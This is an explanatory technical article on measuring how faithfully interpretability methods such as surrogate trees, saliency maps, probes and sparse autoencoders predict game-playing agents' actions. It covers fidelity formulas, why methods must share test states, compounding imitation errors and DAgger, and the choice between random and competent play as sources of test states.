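# Comparing interpretability methods on game-playing systems: shared test states and fair evaluation

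## Explanations of game-playing systems and how they are scored

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning system arrives at its outputs, and game-playing systems have long been among its subjects. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) counts a 2022 study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues among the first on chess. The study traced when in training and in which layers ideas such as the bishop pair appeared in AlphaZero, which learned the game without human examples. In 2024, Karvonen showed that a network trained only on written lists of chess moves kept track of the board, and Jenner and colleagues found a look-ahead computation in Leela, another chess network.

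Other researchers explain game-playing systems with short programs, heat maps or paragraphs of text. Finding out which kind of explanation works best requires a common measure, and the usual one is how accurately an explanation predicts the system's behavior. Researchers work out what the explanation implies the system will do in a set of game positions, then count how often the system does it.

### Target, state, policy, trajectory

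The *target* is the game-playing system whose behaviour someone wants to explain. It may be a neural network or an ordinary program, and it does not learn or otherwise change during the examination.

Tic-tac-toe can illustrate the remaining terms, with its squares numbered 1 to 9, left to right from the top row. A *state* is everything about the game at one moment that the target can act on. In tic-tac-toe, this is the marks on the board and whose turn it is. In poker, it would include the target's own cards but not the opponent's. An *action* is a move. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which uses tic-tac-toe to train language models, gives the game nine actions, one per square, though only moves to free squares are valid. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state.

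Suppose the target is a small program that plays X. Its policy is to make the first possible move from this list: complete a line, block a line that O is about to complete, take the centre, take the lowest-numbered free corner, take the lowest-numbered free square. It opens on 5, and O plays 1. The target takes 3, which threatens the diagonal, so O blocks on 7. O now threatens the left column, so the target blocks on 4. O fails to block the middle row and plays 2, and the target wins on 6. The sequence of states the target faced, with the action it took in each, is a *trajectory*.

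Games suit this kind of work because their rules are exact. In Connect Four, a solver can compute the best columns for any position, and *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) relies on one to label its data. States are also easy to generate, and that project produced 200,000 positions for training alone. An experimenter can also put the target in any state the game software can set up and see what it does, which would be impossible with a driver in traffic. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) alters a state step by step and queries the agent again each time to find the connected region of states where its action stays the same and the smallest changes that alter that action.

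### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes from this that one can assess it only against a definite claim. Some explanations come with such a claim, but others need an extra step to produce one, and that step affects the score.

A *surrogate* is an explanation that can itself run as a policy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes fitting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, a rule list or a sparse linear model, to imitate a complex teacher model. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) did this for agents that play LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using four engine commands. One of their trees tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, then whether the angular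 velocity is at most 0.02, then whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. If all three hold, the tree predicts that the agent will fire the main engine. Running the tree and the agent on the same state checks this prediction.

A *saliency map* gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the decision. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), the map holds a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and every candidate action. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have typically made such maps for a single agent on a few states and inspected them by eye. A map that highlights the left column of a tic-tac-toe board does not specify a move, so the tester has to supply one. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hides everything outside the highlighted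 regions and measures how well the player's action can still be predicted.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more common check on saliency maps, which is to delete the features that the map marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. Researchers also call this drop a fidelity score, but it is different from agreement between predicted and actual moves, so the two scores do not belong in one ranking.

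A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to predict a property of the game from the target's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a state. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the probe succeeds if a flat boundary separates the activations for "feature present" from those for "feature absent". The standard example is a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that linear probes at first failed to recover the states of the 64 squares, while a small nonlinear probe recovered them with an error of about 2%. Linear probes worked once researchers labeled each disc "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

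A probe predicts a fact about the board, which the tester can compare with the real board, but it doesn't predict moves. A network may represent a concept and ignore it when it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) therefore measures which chess concepts a network's move choices favour, separately from what probes can find inside the network. To test whether the network uses the information a probe reads, an experimenter can edit the activations until the probe outputs a different board, then see whether the network's moves change to fit that board.

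A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the target's activations as a combination of a few unnamed features from a large set. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) named the features of an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under a hidden rule. They computed each feature's precision, meaning how often a concept such as "the agent chooses bucket 2" holds when the feature is active. They then measured the share of decisions showing that concept in which at least one sufficiently precise feature was active. On 10,000 held-out activations, with a required precision of 0.8, this share was 78.5% for the shape concepts and 100% for the buckets.

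The bucket result is weaker than it looks. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average, because each feature adds its own false alarms. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder partly to reproduce the agent's action scores, so some of the link between features and actions comes from the training. Still, a claim such as "when this feature is active, the agent will choose bucket 2" can be tested and proved wrong.

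A written explanation predicts an agent's actions only when a reader interprets it. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree to an agent, extract the path of rules that applies in a given state, and have a language model turn the path into prose. They also tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action. In a search-and-rescue game, when the agent was exploring with a long-term goal, GPT-4 predicted correctly in 95% of the sampled cases with the path and 65% without any description of the agent's behaviour. When the agent was rescuing with a short-term goal, the path lowered accuracy from 65% to 40%. These scores depend on both the explanation and the reader, so a comparison of explanations has to use the same reader throughout.

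Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) favour methods that work directly on trained networks, but concede in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these methods often yield metrics with limited predictive power. This is a good reason to require the conversion step even where it is awkward.

### Fidelity

Once every explanation yields a prediction for every state, one formula covers them all:

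$$F_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[\,1 - d(e(s), \pi(s))\,\big]$$

In this formula, $s$ is a state, $\pi(s)$ is the target's action in that state, and $e(s)$ is the action predicted from the explanation, using any reader or extra model needed to get a prediction. The distance $d$ runs from 0, when the prediction and action are the same, to 1, when they are as far apart as the scale allows. The *state distribution* $\mu$ is how often each state occurs under a given method of gathering states, and $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}$ is the average over states, weighted by those frequencies. *Fidelity*, $F_\mu(e)$, is the average agreement between explanation and target, from 0 to 1.

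Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* also defines fidelity as one minus an expected loss. Qian and colleagues use the simplest distance, 0 for the same action and 1 for any other, so fidelity is the share of states where the two choose the same action. Games with bet sizes or steering angles need a graded distance.

This example uses the tic-tac-toe program again, with a surrogate that has all of the program's rules except the blocking rule. X is to move in each of these states.

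| State | X holds | O holds | Target plays | Surrogate plays | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3, 5 | 1, 7 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 5, 9 | 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With equal weight on the five states, fidelity is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. In state E, the target plays 3 to stop O from completing the top row, while the surrogate plays 3 because it is the first free corner. The formula counts this as full agreement because it compares only moves, not the reasons for them.

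If state C instead has half the weight and each of the other four states has one eighth, fidelity falls to 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, although neither the target nor the surrogate has changed. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without its state distribution. Changing the distribution can even reverse the ranking of two explanations.

Tic-tac-toe has few enough states that testers could check them all and require an explanation to match the system's behavior exactly in each one. Chess and Atari games have too many states for that, so testers estimate fidelity from a sample.

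### Four common sources of states

The easiest way to gather states is to play random legal moves. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that work with images and text, takes its boards for the game Breakthrough from a random player, on the grounds that random play reaches boards that the models would be unlikely to reach.

One can also let the target play and record the states it reaches. Qian and colleagues did this with their trained agents for 1,000 episodes (complete games) per environment. Expert states come from play by strong humans or a solver. The Connect Four positions in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* are close to this type because each player mostly makes best or value-preserving moves, with random moves mixed in at a rate between 0 and 50%.

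Finally, the surrogate can play while the target supplies the action it would have taken in each state. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure of this kind, DAgger, in which the first batch of states comes from the target's play and later batches come from the surrogate's, while the correct actions always come from the target. Papers on imitation call the target the "expert" even when it plays badly, so "expert states" in such a paper usually means states from the target's play.

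Bewley uses separate symbols for fidelity measured on the target's states, the surrogate's states, and states chosen because they are interesting, and expects the three results to differ.

### Fidelity, playing strength and human understanding

A surrogate can also play the game, but how well it plays is a different measure from how often it matches the agent. Qian and colleagues tested surrogates for a LunarLander agent trained with DQN, a standard learning algorithm. Their decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's total reward. A logistic regression agreed less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned 198.4% of the agent's reward.

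They conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent with something readable. For someone who wants to understand the agent, fidelity should be the main measure, because a model that earns twice the agent's reward behaves differently from the agent. Bewley, building on an older argument by Zhou about extracting rules from neural networks, says that researchers have to choose between these two aims, and that a surrogate that outperforms its target may hide the target's limitations.

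A surrogate that matches its target more closely can also perform worse. In a driving task that Bewley cites, the largest decision trees matched unseen test data more than 99.9% of the time, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In a game, one wrong move can take the surrogate into states that the target never visits, where it hasn't learned what to do. *ORCAID* (2026) sensibly reports the surrogate's reward separately from its error against the target's actions.

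A system's playing strength may have little to do with how hard it is to explain. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct 75 hidden game programs from their behaviour. The rank correlation between a program's playing strength and the difficulty of recovering it was only 0.10, but each program was among the top 15 of 40 candidates for its game, so the range of strength was narrow.

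Ease of understanding is a separate property, since a tree with ten thousand nodes could match the target everywhere and still be useless to a reader. Kohler and colleagues approximate readability without human subjects by rewriting each policy as a plain sequence of operations, then measuring how long it takes to compute one action and how many bytes the program fills. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for testing what people can do with an explanation, because asking whether they feel they understand it yields only opinions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants tried to identify agents' goals from explanations, and with the best method they were right only 53.0% of the time.

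Even a good test of understanding can measure the wrong thing. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pac-Man, and marked the answers against the tree rather than the agent it was meant to explain. They also based the questions on a version of the tree cut to a depth of three for legibility, while their fidelity and reward figures come from the full tree. The fidelity score therefore does not describe the explanation that participants read.

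## Why every method must be tested on the same states

Published fidelity figures come from many different sets of states. Qian and colleagues, for example, used states from their agents' own play. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) used two kinds of set. For simple control tasks, the set was an even grid over the possible states. A racing game has far too many possible screen images for a grid, so the set was a tenth of the recorded play, held back for testing. Someone who compares figures like these to find the best method can pick the wrong one, even if every figure is correct, because the figures come from different tests.

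### A better method with a lower score

Suppose the states of a game fall into two groups. Group A contains the states that are common in competent play, and group B those that mostly weak or random players reach. Methods X and Y explain the same target, and their predictions match its actions at these rates:

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% |
| Y | 92% | 65% |

Y is more accurate in both groups. But suppose the team behind X tests it on recordings of strong play, where 90% of the states belong to A, while the team behind Y uses mostly random games, where only 30% do. Their results are:

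$$F(X) = 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.870$$
$$F(Y) = 0.3 \times 0.92 + 0.7 \times 0.65 = 0.731$$

X appears to lead by 13.9 percentage points. Neither team has miscalculated, and larger samples would only make both figures more precise. The error becomes visible once someone runs each method on the other team's states as well:

| Test set | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X's states (90% A) | **87.0%** | 89.3% |
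| Y's states (30% A) | 69.0% | **73.1%** |

The two teams published the figures in bold. Within each row both methods face the same states, and Y wins both rows.

Y would also win on any other mix. If a share $p$ of a common test set belongs to A, Y's lead is $0.02p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 - 0.03p$, which is between 2 and 5 points for any $p$. This assumes that the mix of states inside each group stays the same, since the 90% and the 92% are averages over many states. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

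### Where the false lead comes from

A little algebra separates the real difference between two methods from the part that their test sets produced. Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ be the distributions on which the two teams tested, and let $\nu$ be any third distribution that serves as common ground. Adding and subtracting $F_\nu(X)$ and $F_\nu(Y)$ and then regrouping gives

$$F_{\mu_X}(X) - F_{\mu_Y}(Y) = \underbrace{[F_\nu(X) - F_\nu(Y)]}_{\text{same states}} + \underbrace{[F_{\mu_X}(X) - F_\nu(X)]}_{\text{X's distribution term}} - \underbrace{[F_{\mu_Y}(Y) - F_\nu(Y)]}_{\text{Y's distribution term}}$$

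The first bracket is the comparison a reader wants. Each of the other two measures how much one method's score changes when the tester replaces the common states with that method's own. A positive distribution term is a *method-specific advantage*, a gain in score that comes from the way that method was tested and not from the quality of its explanation.

In the example, take a common set with equal numbers of A and B states. X scores 75.0% on it and Y 78.5%, so the first bracket is −3.5 points. X's own set raises its score by 12.0 points, and Y's own set lowers its score by 5.4. The sum is −3.5 + 12.0 + 5.4 = 13.9, the lead that the two teams' figures suggested. Other choices of common set divide the same total differently:

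| Common set | Difference on it (X − Y) | X's distribution term | Y's distribution term | Apparent lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A | −3.5 | +12.0 | −5.4 | 13.9 |
| X's states (90% A) | −2.3 | 0 | −16.2 | 13.9 |
| Y's states (30% A) | −4.1 | +18.0 | 0 | 13.9 |

With only two groups of states, a distribution term is the product of two differences: the method's own share of A states minus the common share, and its accuracy on A minus its accuracy on B. For X and the 50% set, that is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. The mix of states therefore doesn't affect the score of a method that is equally accurate in both groups. Separate test sets raise scores most for methods that are much more accurate in some states than in others, provided their developers happen to test them mostly in the states where they do well.

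The two published scores give only the left side of the equation, so the three brackets can't be worked out from them. Someone has to run at least one method on the other's states. This usually takes little compute when the target is a game-playing system, but it requires either the states or a working copy of the explanation. If a paper publishes neither, its fidelity figure can't be used in a comparison.

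If both teams drew different samples from the same distribution, the distribution terms would average out to zero. Identical states would still be better, because the tester can compare the methods state by state and chance variation in the sample affects both alike.

### When the ranking depends on the mix

A *shared test set* is one fixed list of states, chosen without reference to any method, on which the tester scores every method. It removes the distribution terms, but its makeup can still decide the winner. Suppose the accuracies are these instead:

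| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% |
| Y | 85% | 80% |

X is now 10 points better in states from competent play (A states), and Y is 20 points better in the rest. On a shared set with a share $p$ of A states, X scores $0.60 + 0.35p$ and Y scores $0.80 + 0.05p$, so X's lead is $0.30p - 0.20$. Both methods score 83.3% at $p = 2/3$, and X wins only above that share. At 90% A states, X leads by 91.5% to 84.5%, while at 30%, Y leads by 81.5% to 70.5%.

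Both results are correct, and both tests treat the methods alike. X better describes what the target does in ordinary play, and Y better describes what it does in unusual positions. The overall score alone hides this difference, so testers should also report the accuracies for A and B, which let readers work out the ranking for any mix of the two. The methods tie when the share of states from A equals Y's lead in B divided by the sum of the two leads, here 20 / (10 + 20), or two thirds.

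The example also shows why the tester should fix the list of states before seeing any scores. Otherwise, someone who favours X could try several mixes and publish the one with 90% A states, while still testing every method on the same states.

### How far the gap can move

If two testers use slightly different shared sets, they will want to know whether the difference could matter. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the *total variation distance*:

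$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |\mu(s)-\nu(s)|$$

The total variation distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no states in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. For the test sets with 90% and 30% A states, with the same mix inside each group, the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

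In each state $s$, let $g(s)$ be X's agreement with the target minus Y's. It lies between −1, where Y is completely right and X completely wrong, and 1, where it is the other way round. The gap between the two fidelities is the average of $g$, so replacing $\mu$ by $\nu$ changes the gap by

$$\Big|\sum_s \big(\mu(s)-\nu(s)\big)\,g(s)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_s |\mu(s)-\nu(s)| \;=\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)$$

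Changing the shared distribution of test states changes the gap between two methods' scores by at most twice the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If method X leads by 7 percentage points, it stays ahead after any change with a distance below 0.035.

The bound is too loose to be of much use for large changes. Between the sets with 90% and 30% A states, it allows the gap to move by 120 points, but in the second example the gap moved by 18, from 7 points in X's favour to 11 in Y's. The bound is this loose because it allows for one method being right wherever the other is wrong. If a tester knows that $g$ stays between $m$ and $M$, subtracting the midpoint from $g$ tightens the bound to $(M-m)\,\mathrm{TV}$. In the example, X's average advantage within each group ranges from −0.20 to 0.10, so the tighter bound is 0.30 × 0.6, which equals the 18-point change exactly.

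In long games, even rare changes in how moves are chosen can alter the distribution of states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a player who hands control to an expert with probability $\beta$ at each step. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one handover is at most $T\beta$. Games without a handover are unaffected, so the total variation distance between the distributions of states with and without the expert is also at most $T\beta$. The same argument applies to random moves, which testers sometimes add to make recorded games more varied. With one random move in a thousand and games of 100 moves, the distance could reach almost 0.1, and the gap between two methods' scores could in principle change by almost 20 points. Two testers who both report using "the target's play" may therefore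 have used different distributions if one of them added random moves.

### Surrogates that drift

A surrogate that plays the game itself produces its own states, which can differ from the target's even when the surrogate is a close copy. The tic-tac-toe surrogate from the previous section, which lacks the blocking rule, makes the same first two moves as the target. But when O threatens the left column, the surrogate plays 9, and if O then plays 4, O wins. On the four states of the target's game, the surrogate agrees with the target in three. Its own game has only three states, of which it agrees in two, and never reaches the position in which the target won.

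In a longer game, the surrogate has to keep playing after its mistake. The standard way to build a surrogate is to record the target's play and fit a model to the recorded states and actions, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Such a model is trained only on states that the target reaches, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where another is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

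In their bound, $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the surrogate $\hat\pi$ differs from the target $\pi^*$ on the target's states, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The surrogate and the target follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at all during the episode is at most $T\epsilon$. After a disagreement, the surrogate at worst incurs the full loss at every step, and there are at most $T$ steps, so the expected extra loss is at most $T \times T\epsilon$.

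If each disagreement with the target counts as 1 and each agreement as 0, the bound applies to fidelity. In a game of $T$ moves, a surrogate with a fidelity of $1-\epsilon$ on the states the target reaches has a fidelity of at least $1-T\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself. When $T=100$, a fidelity of 99.9% on the target's states guarantees at least 90% on the surrogate's, but at 99% the lower bound falls to zero.

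These are worst cases, but errors really can grow this way. Ross and colleagues repeat an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts the next item of a sequence from the previous one. The model errs with probability $\epsilon$ when it receives the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of errors over $T$ items is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

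For $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ this comes to about 29 errors, where a test on correct inputs would have found one.

Recording more of the target's play doesn't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human. More laps by the human did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., they trained controllers to imitate a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controllers often got stuck against obstacles, where the planner had never been.

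### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In full, the procedure is:

1. Record the target's play and fit a first surrogate to it.
2. Let the surrogate play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the target what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the new states and answers to all the earlier data, fit a new surrogate to everything, and return to step 2.
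5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the target can take control for some of the steps, since a poor surrogate may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach. In Mario, this raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 with the surrogate always in control to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. In the kart game, a controller trained with one new lap per round never fell off the track after 15 rounds.

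The theoretical bound improves because the error is measured on the states the surrogate reaches when it plays. If its error rate on those states is $\epsilon$, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over afterwards. When the target can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the game. But if one blunder loses the game, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the old one. If the cost just counts disagreements, $u$ is at most 1.

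Ross and colleagues also proved that DAgger finds such a surrogate. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one surrogate's error on its own states is close to the lowest average error that any single surrogate of the permitted type could achieve on all the states gathered. The proof requires a strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) loss function, which has a single best fit. Decision trees, which are among the most common surrogates, don't meet this requirement. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger for decision trees, and states that the theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over. As a heuristic, VIPER refits a tree to the accumulated data in each round with a standard tree-growing algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also use DAgger to fit the tree from which their language model writes explanations, so the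 explanations rest partly on states the agent didn't reach by itself.

The added states can be a drawback in an explanation. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that some of them might never occur in the target's play and yet affect the structure of the tree. A tree small enough to read has a limited number of branches, and those used for the surrogate's mistakes are not available for the target's usual behaviour.

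Li and colleagues compared several trees on a version of the Atari game Pong, limiting each to a size of 80. VIPER without the added states produced a tree with equivalent fidelity, but it scored −7.6 on average, against 21.0 for the better trees. A tree can also play well while visiting rather different states from the target, as full VIPER did. Its maximum mean discrepancy, a measure on which 0 means identical distributions, was 0.3445. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses only the target's states but penalises serious mistakes more heavily, played comparably with a discrepancy of 0.0871.

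Later work suggests that the quadratic bound may be avoidable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily when it gives less probability to the target's action. The paper proved that if the target is deterministic and the surrogate applies one rule at every step, the reward lost by the surrogate grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. If the total reward is bounded regardless of episode length, the lost reward doesn't grow with length. Experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider agreed with these results.

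However, these results assume that the chosen type of surrogate can represent the target exactly, which is seldom true of one kept small on purpose. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested a case where the assumption fails. Their target saw the full state of a simulated body, while the imitator saw only the last three observations. On three walking and running tasks, with episodes of between 50 and 450 steps, loss grew strongly with episode length under behaviour cloning and more weakly under DAgger. They suggest that the imitator's inability to represent the target may be a more fundamental cause of the loss than a shortage of data. A small tree is limited by its number of branches rather than by missing information, but it seems reasonable to expect similar trouble.

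According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding errors appear less harmful when states and actions are discrete, as they are on a game board. For continuous control, such as steering, the paper cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that no change to the learning procedure can rule out errors that grow exponentially.

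Drift can lead teams to test their explanations on different states without intending to. If two teams each hold back a tenth of their data for testing, the team using behaviour cloning will test on the target's states, while the team using DAgger will test on a mixture of the target's states and those of its own surrogates. The two trees may well have the profiles of X and Y in the second example, with the cloned tree better in the target's usual states and the DAgger tree better elsewhere. Each team's held-out data will then favour its own tree.

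### Judging each method where it will be used

One might object that testing two methods on the same mixture of states is also unfair if people will use one to study ordinary play and the other to investigate strange failures. DAgger's goal lends this objection some support, since the algorithm is designed to reduce a surrogate's error on the states that this particular surrogate will meet.

The intended use should determine the distribution of test states, and every method that someone might choose for that use can be run on the same distribution. In the second example, a chess coach who wants to explain strong play might use the set with 90% A states and should pick X, which scores 91.5% to Y's 84.5%. An engineer looking into odd positions might use the set with 30% A states and should pick Y, which scores 81.5% to X's 70.5%. Scoring X only on the coach's set and Y only on the engineer's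 would give 91.5% to 81.5%, which helps neither of them choose.

A shared set of test states can still be a poor choice. Dahlin and colleagues scored all their trees on the same grid. For CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, they divided each of the four measurements that make up a state into ten steps, giving 10,000 states. But every episode starts within 0.05 of zero on all four measurements, and good players probably never reach much of the grid. Dahlin and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why agreement with the target had no obvious connection to reward for one of their two kinds of tree. Their comparison treats the trees equally, but it is weak evidence of how well they match the target in actual play.

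The objection is harder to answer when a surrogate will replace the target, because each candidate will then create its own states. The tester can fix the starting positions, the opponents and the length of the games, let every surrogate play from there, and compare the rewards. All the surrogates still share one stated distribution, though it covers only the conditions at the start. Agreement with the target along each surrogate's own path is also worth reporting as a sign of drift, but it should not decide the ranking. A surrogate that gets stuck, as Mario did against his obstacle, fills its own test set with near-copies of a single state, so its agreement score depends mostly on whether it agrees with the target there.

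Another option is to pool the states from all the surrogates' games and score every surrogate on the whole pool. All the surrogates are then tested on the same states, but the pool depends on which methods are included, so adding a surrogate that plays badly can change how the others rank. The problem is worse when a tester builds the inputs from the explanations themselves. Choosing the states before any of the surrogates exist avoids this problem.

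## Choosing where the test states come from

The tester has to choose a source for the test states, even when fixing the list before any surrogate exists. The usual sources are random actions, the target's own play, expert play, an even grid over everything a state can contain, and mixtures of these. The source only determines which states go on the list. The target still supplies the correct answer in each one, so when random actions produce the states, the surrogate has to predict what the target would do there, not the random actions themselves.

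The tic-tac-toe program from the first section shows how much two sources of test states can differ. At X's second turn, the board holds one X and one O, and there are 9 × 8 = 72 such boards. The program always opens on square 5, so its own games can reach only 8 of them, against any opponent. Random games can reach all 72, and eight out of nine of them open on a different square from the program's.

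### Random actions

A player that picks legal moves at random is not tied to any explanation method, so no team can complain that a rival chose the test states. Random play takes little compute, because it needs neither a search nor a run of the target network. Anyone with the same game software and the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator) can reproduce the list of states exactly. Random play also reaches states that the target avoids, which matters to anyone studying what the target does when a game goes wrong.

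*VS-Bench* also gives wider coverage as the reason for most of its random-action states. Besides Breakthrough, it uses them in a zombie-fighting game and a two-player chase on a flat plane, because random agents reach a broader range of states than the models do. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, it uses them because random play can cover most of the small state space. But all these states test whether a model can read a screenshot. For predicting another player's next action, a task much closer to a fidelity test, the benchmark relies mainly on purposeful play, such as a search program in Breakthrough and human players in the cooking game Overcooked. Random players appear in that task only in some pairings, which supply 100 of the 400 samples in one game and 80 of 400 in another. Because the benchmark tests models that play games, not explanations of them, it supports using random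 states for coverage but gives little evidence about whether they make a good fidelity test.

The main objection to random play is that it rarely reaches positions that arise only after a long run of sensible moves, so few of them will appear on the list. If every turn offers $b$ legal moves, random play follows a particular line of $d$ moves with probability $b^{-d}$. With ten legal moves per turn and a line of six moves, that is one in a million. Games may also end early because neither side defends itself.

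The target's behaviour in random states may also be unimportant. If such positions never appeared in training, the network's outputs for them may be accidents of its training. An explanation that correctly describes the network's usual play then loses points for failing to predict those outputs.

Random test states can also favor a method that learned from random states. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Plotzki and Peitz (2026) fitted two models of a fluid heated from below, which a controller tries to calm with twelve heaters. One model learned from 3,300 simulated runs with random heater settings, and the other from runs by a controller as it learned. The controllers learned to merge the fluid's four circulating cells into two. The model trained on random settings could not predict the two-cell flow, which was very rare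 in its data. The other model could, but it was less accurate on the four-cell flow at the start of a run.

These models are of a fluid, but surrogates for a policy could easily go wrong in the same way. A test would favour a surrogate that learned from the same kind of states it uses, whether those come from random actions or skilled play. Before calling a list of random-action states neutral, a tester should check how each method gathered its data.

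### An error that random games rarely expose

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much random games can miss. The study concerns *code world models*, programs that a language model writes to reproduce the rules of a game. Given a state and a move, the program computes the next state, and a planner uses it to look ahead. Developers typically accept such a program once it gives the right next state for every move in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín asked whether a program that passes this check is good enough to play with. The study tests models of game rules rather than explanations of networks, but the check closely resembles a fidelity test on random-action states.

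For small games with complete rules, test states from random games were enough to check a program. A tic-tac-toe program that passed the check was also correct on all 5,478 states that can occur in a game, apart from a convention about finished games that doesn't affect play. In larger games, the programs either failed the check or made almost no errors in the states that the planner visited.

To produce a failure, Aguilar Martín needed a game in which random and competent play reach different positions, and used a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board. Competent play came from a search program with a fixed budget and wasn't necessarily perfect. Games stop after 100 plies (a ply is one move by one player). In competent play, 43% of games reached this limit and the average length was 52 plies, compared with 3% and 32 plies in random play.

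Aguilar Martín then added a rule that at the limit, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided about half of the competent games. In a separate count of 3,000 random games, 5.2% reached the limit, but most of those ended with equal pieces, and the rule decided only 76 games, or 2.5%. A program that lacks the rule passes the check if no game in the sample depends on it. If the rule decides a share $r$ of random games and the sample holds $N$ games, the chance of this is

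$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and 40 games, the chance is about 36%. It takes 117 random games to bring it below 5%.

To measure the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín tested a hand-written agent that planned without it against an opponent that knew all the rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the agent's win rate was 0.404 over 2,400 games. An agent with the full rules scored 0.495 against the same opponent, a difference of 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). Programs that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules and that passed the check did even worse, with a win rate of 0.345 against 0.499 for the full rules. These programs may contain errors besides the missing rule.

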